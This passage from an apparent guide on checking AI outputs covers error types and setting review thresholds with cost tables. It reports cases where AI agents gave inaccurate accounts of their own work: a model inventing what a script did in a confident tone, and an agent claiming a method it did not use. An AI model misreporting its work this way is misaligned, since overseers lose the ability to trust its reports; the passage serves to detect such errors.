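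**Faulty inferences** can pass every check. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Average order value rose from $74.48 to $79.10, so sales grew in March." Both averages match the ledger. But if orders fell from 1,400 in February to 1,240 in March, sales fell from $104,272 to $98,084. To catch the error, a checker would have to take the number of orders into account. A language model reading the answer might do so, but none of the comparisons in the table requires it.

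**Claims without reference data** remain unresolved. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an AI-written account of one person's life with that person's records. For 29.5% of the items, the audit could neither confirm nor refute the account. These items include both invented events and real ones that nobody had recorded. Luo and colleagues found that their verifier may also leave claims in investment memos unresolved when they concern events after the reporting period, even if a memo's whole outlook depends on them.

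Correct figures can make the claims around them look more reliable than they are. In a session described in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files. In the same confident tone, it invented a description of what one of the project's scripts did and built an analysis on an experimental design it hadn't checked. A figure check would have passed the tables and not covered the rest. The researcher noticed the problems only because parts of the model's account were inconsistent.

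A misnamed method is easier to find by reading the log. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many unique documents several overlapping collections contained. The agent reported using capture-recapture, but it scaled up a count from a small sample, which ignores the overlap. An automated critic caught the discrepancy by reading the whole run. Repeating the agent's arithmetic would have confirmed the result without revealing the error.

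**Errors in the reference data**, such as the outdated Indian tax rule discussed earlier, are the hardest to notice because the comparison produces a match. Only a second, independent source can reveal them.

### Choosing a threshold

Many checks produce a score, and the team decides how high it must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors and creates more work. If *C* is the cost of reviewing one flag, *L* is the loss from one missed error, and reviewers recognize every error they are shown, then

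total cost = *C* × flags + *L* × missed errors

The table applies this to the 10,000 claims with 300 errors. Each review takes a few minutes and costs $3. The middle row shows the check from the start of this section, and the other two rows show invented settings of the same check.

| Recall and false-positive rate | Flags | Missed errors | Total cost if *L* is $20 | Total cost if *L* is $100 | Total cost if *L* is $500 |
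|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 1% | 277 | 120 | **$3,231** | $12,831 | $60,831 |
| 80% and 5% | 725 | 60 | $3,375 | **$8,175** | $32,175 |
| 95% and 30% | 3,195 | 15 | $9,885 | $11,085 | **$17,085** |

Each setting is the cheapest for one kind of error. Moving from the first setting to the second adds 448 flags and catches 60 more errors, at about $22 per additional error. Moving from the second to the third adds 2,470 flags and catches 45 more errors, at about $165 per additional error. Lowering the threshold makes sense only while missing an error costs more than catching it.

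*HalluPeer* (2026), which studies hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, includes a real example of this trade-off. Human experts found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20, with about three false flags. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total. An editor using the smaller model would read about 84 more reviews for each extra hallucinated review caught. This might be worthwhile before rejecting a paper, but hardly for a routine quality survey.

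A fixed limit on false positives doesn't account for the harm from false flags and missed errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sets its detector's threshold to flag no more than 30% of correct answers, and the detector then catches 66% to 88% of wrong ones, depending on the question set. If only 3% of answers were wrong, between 6% and 8% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The paper cautions that the 30% limit needs to be tested against local needs and the harm from unnecessary warnings.

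Reviewers' time can set a stricter limit than the cost formula. If a team can review only 300 flags a month, the second setting leaves 425 unread, and the errors among them go uncaught. The team could rank flags by expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, and review the highest first. A doubtful refund of $495 would then come before a doubtful delivery time, even if the delivery time is more likely to be wrong.
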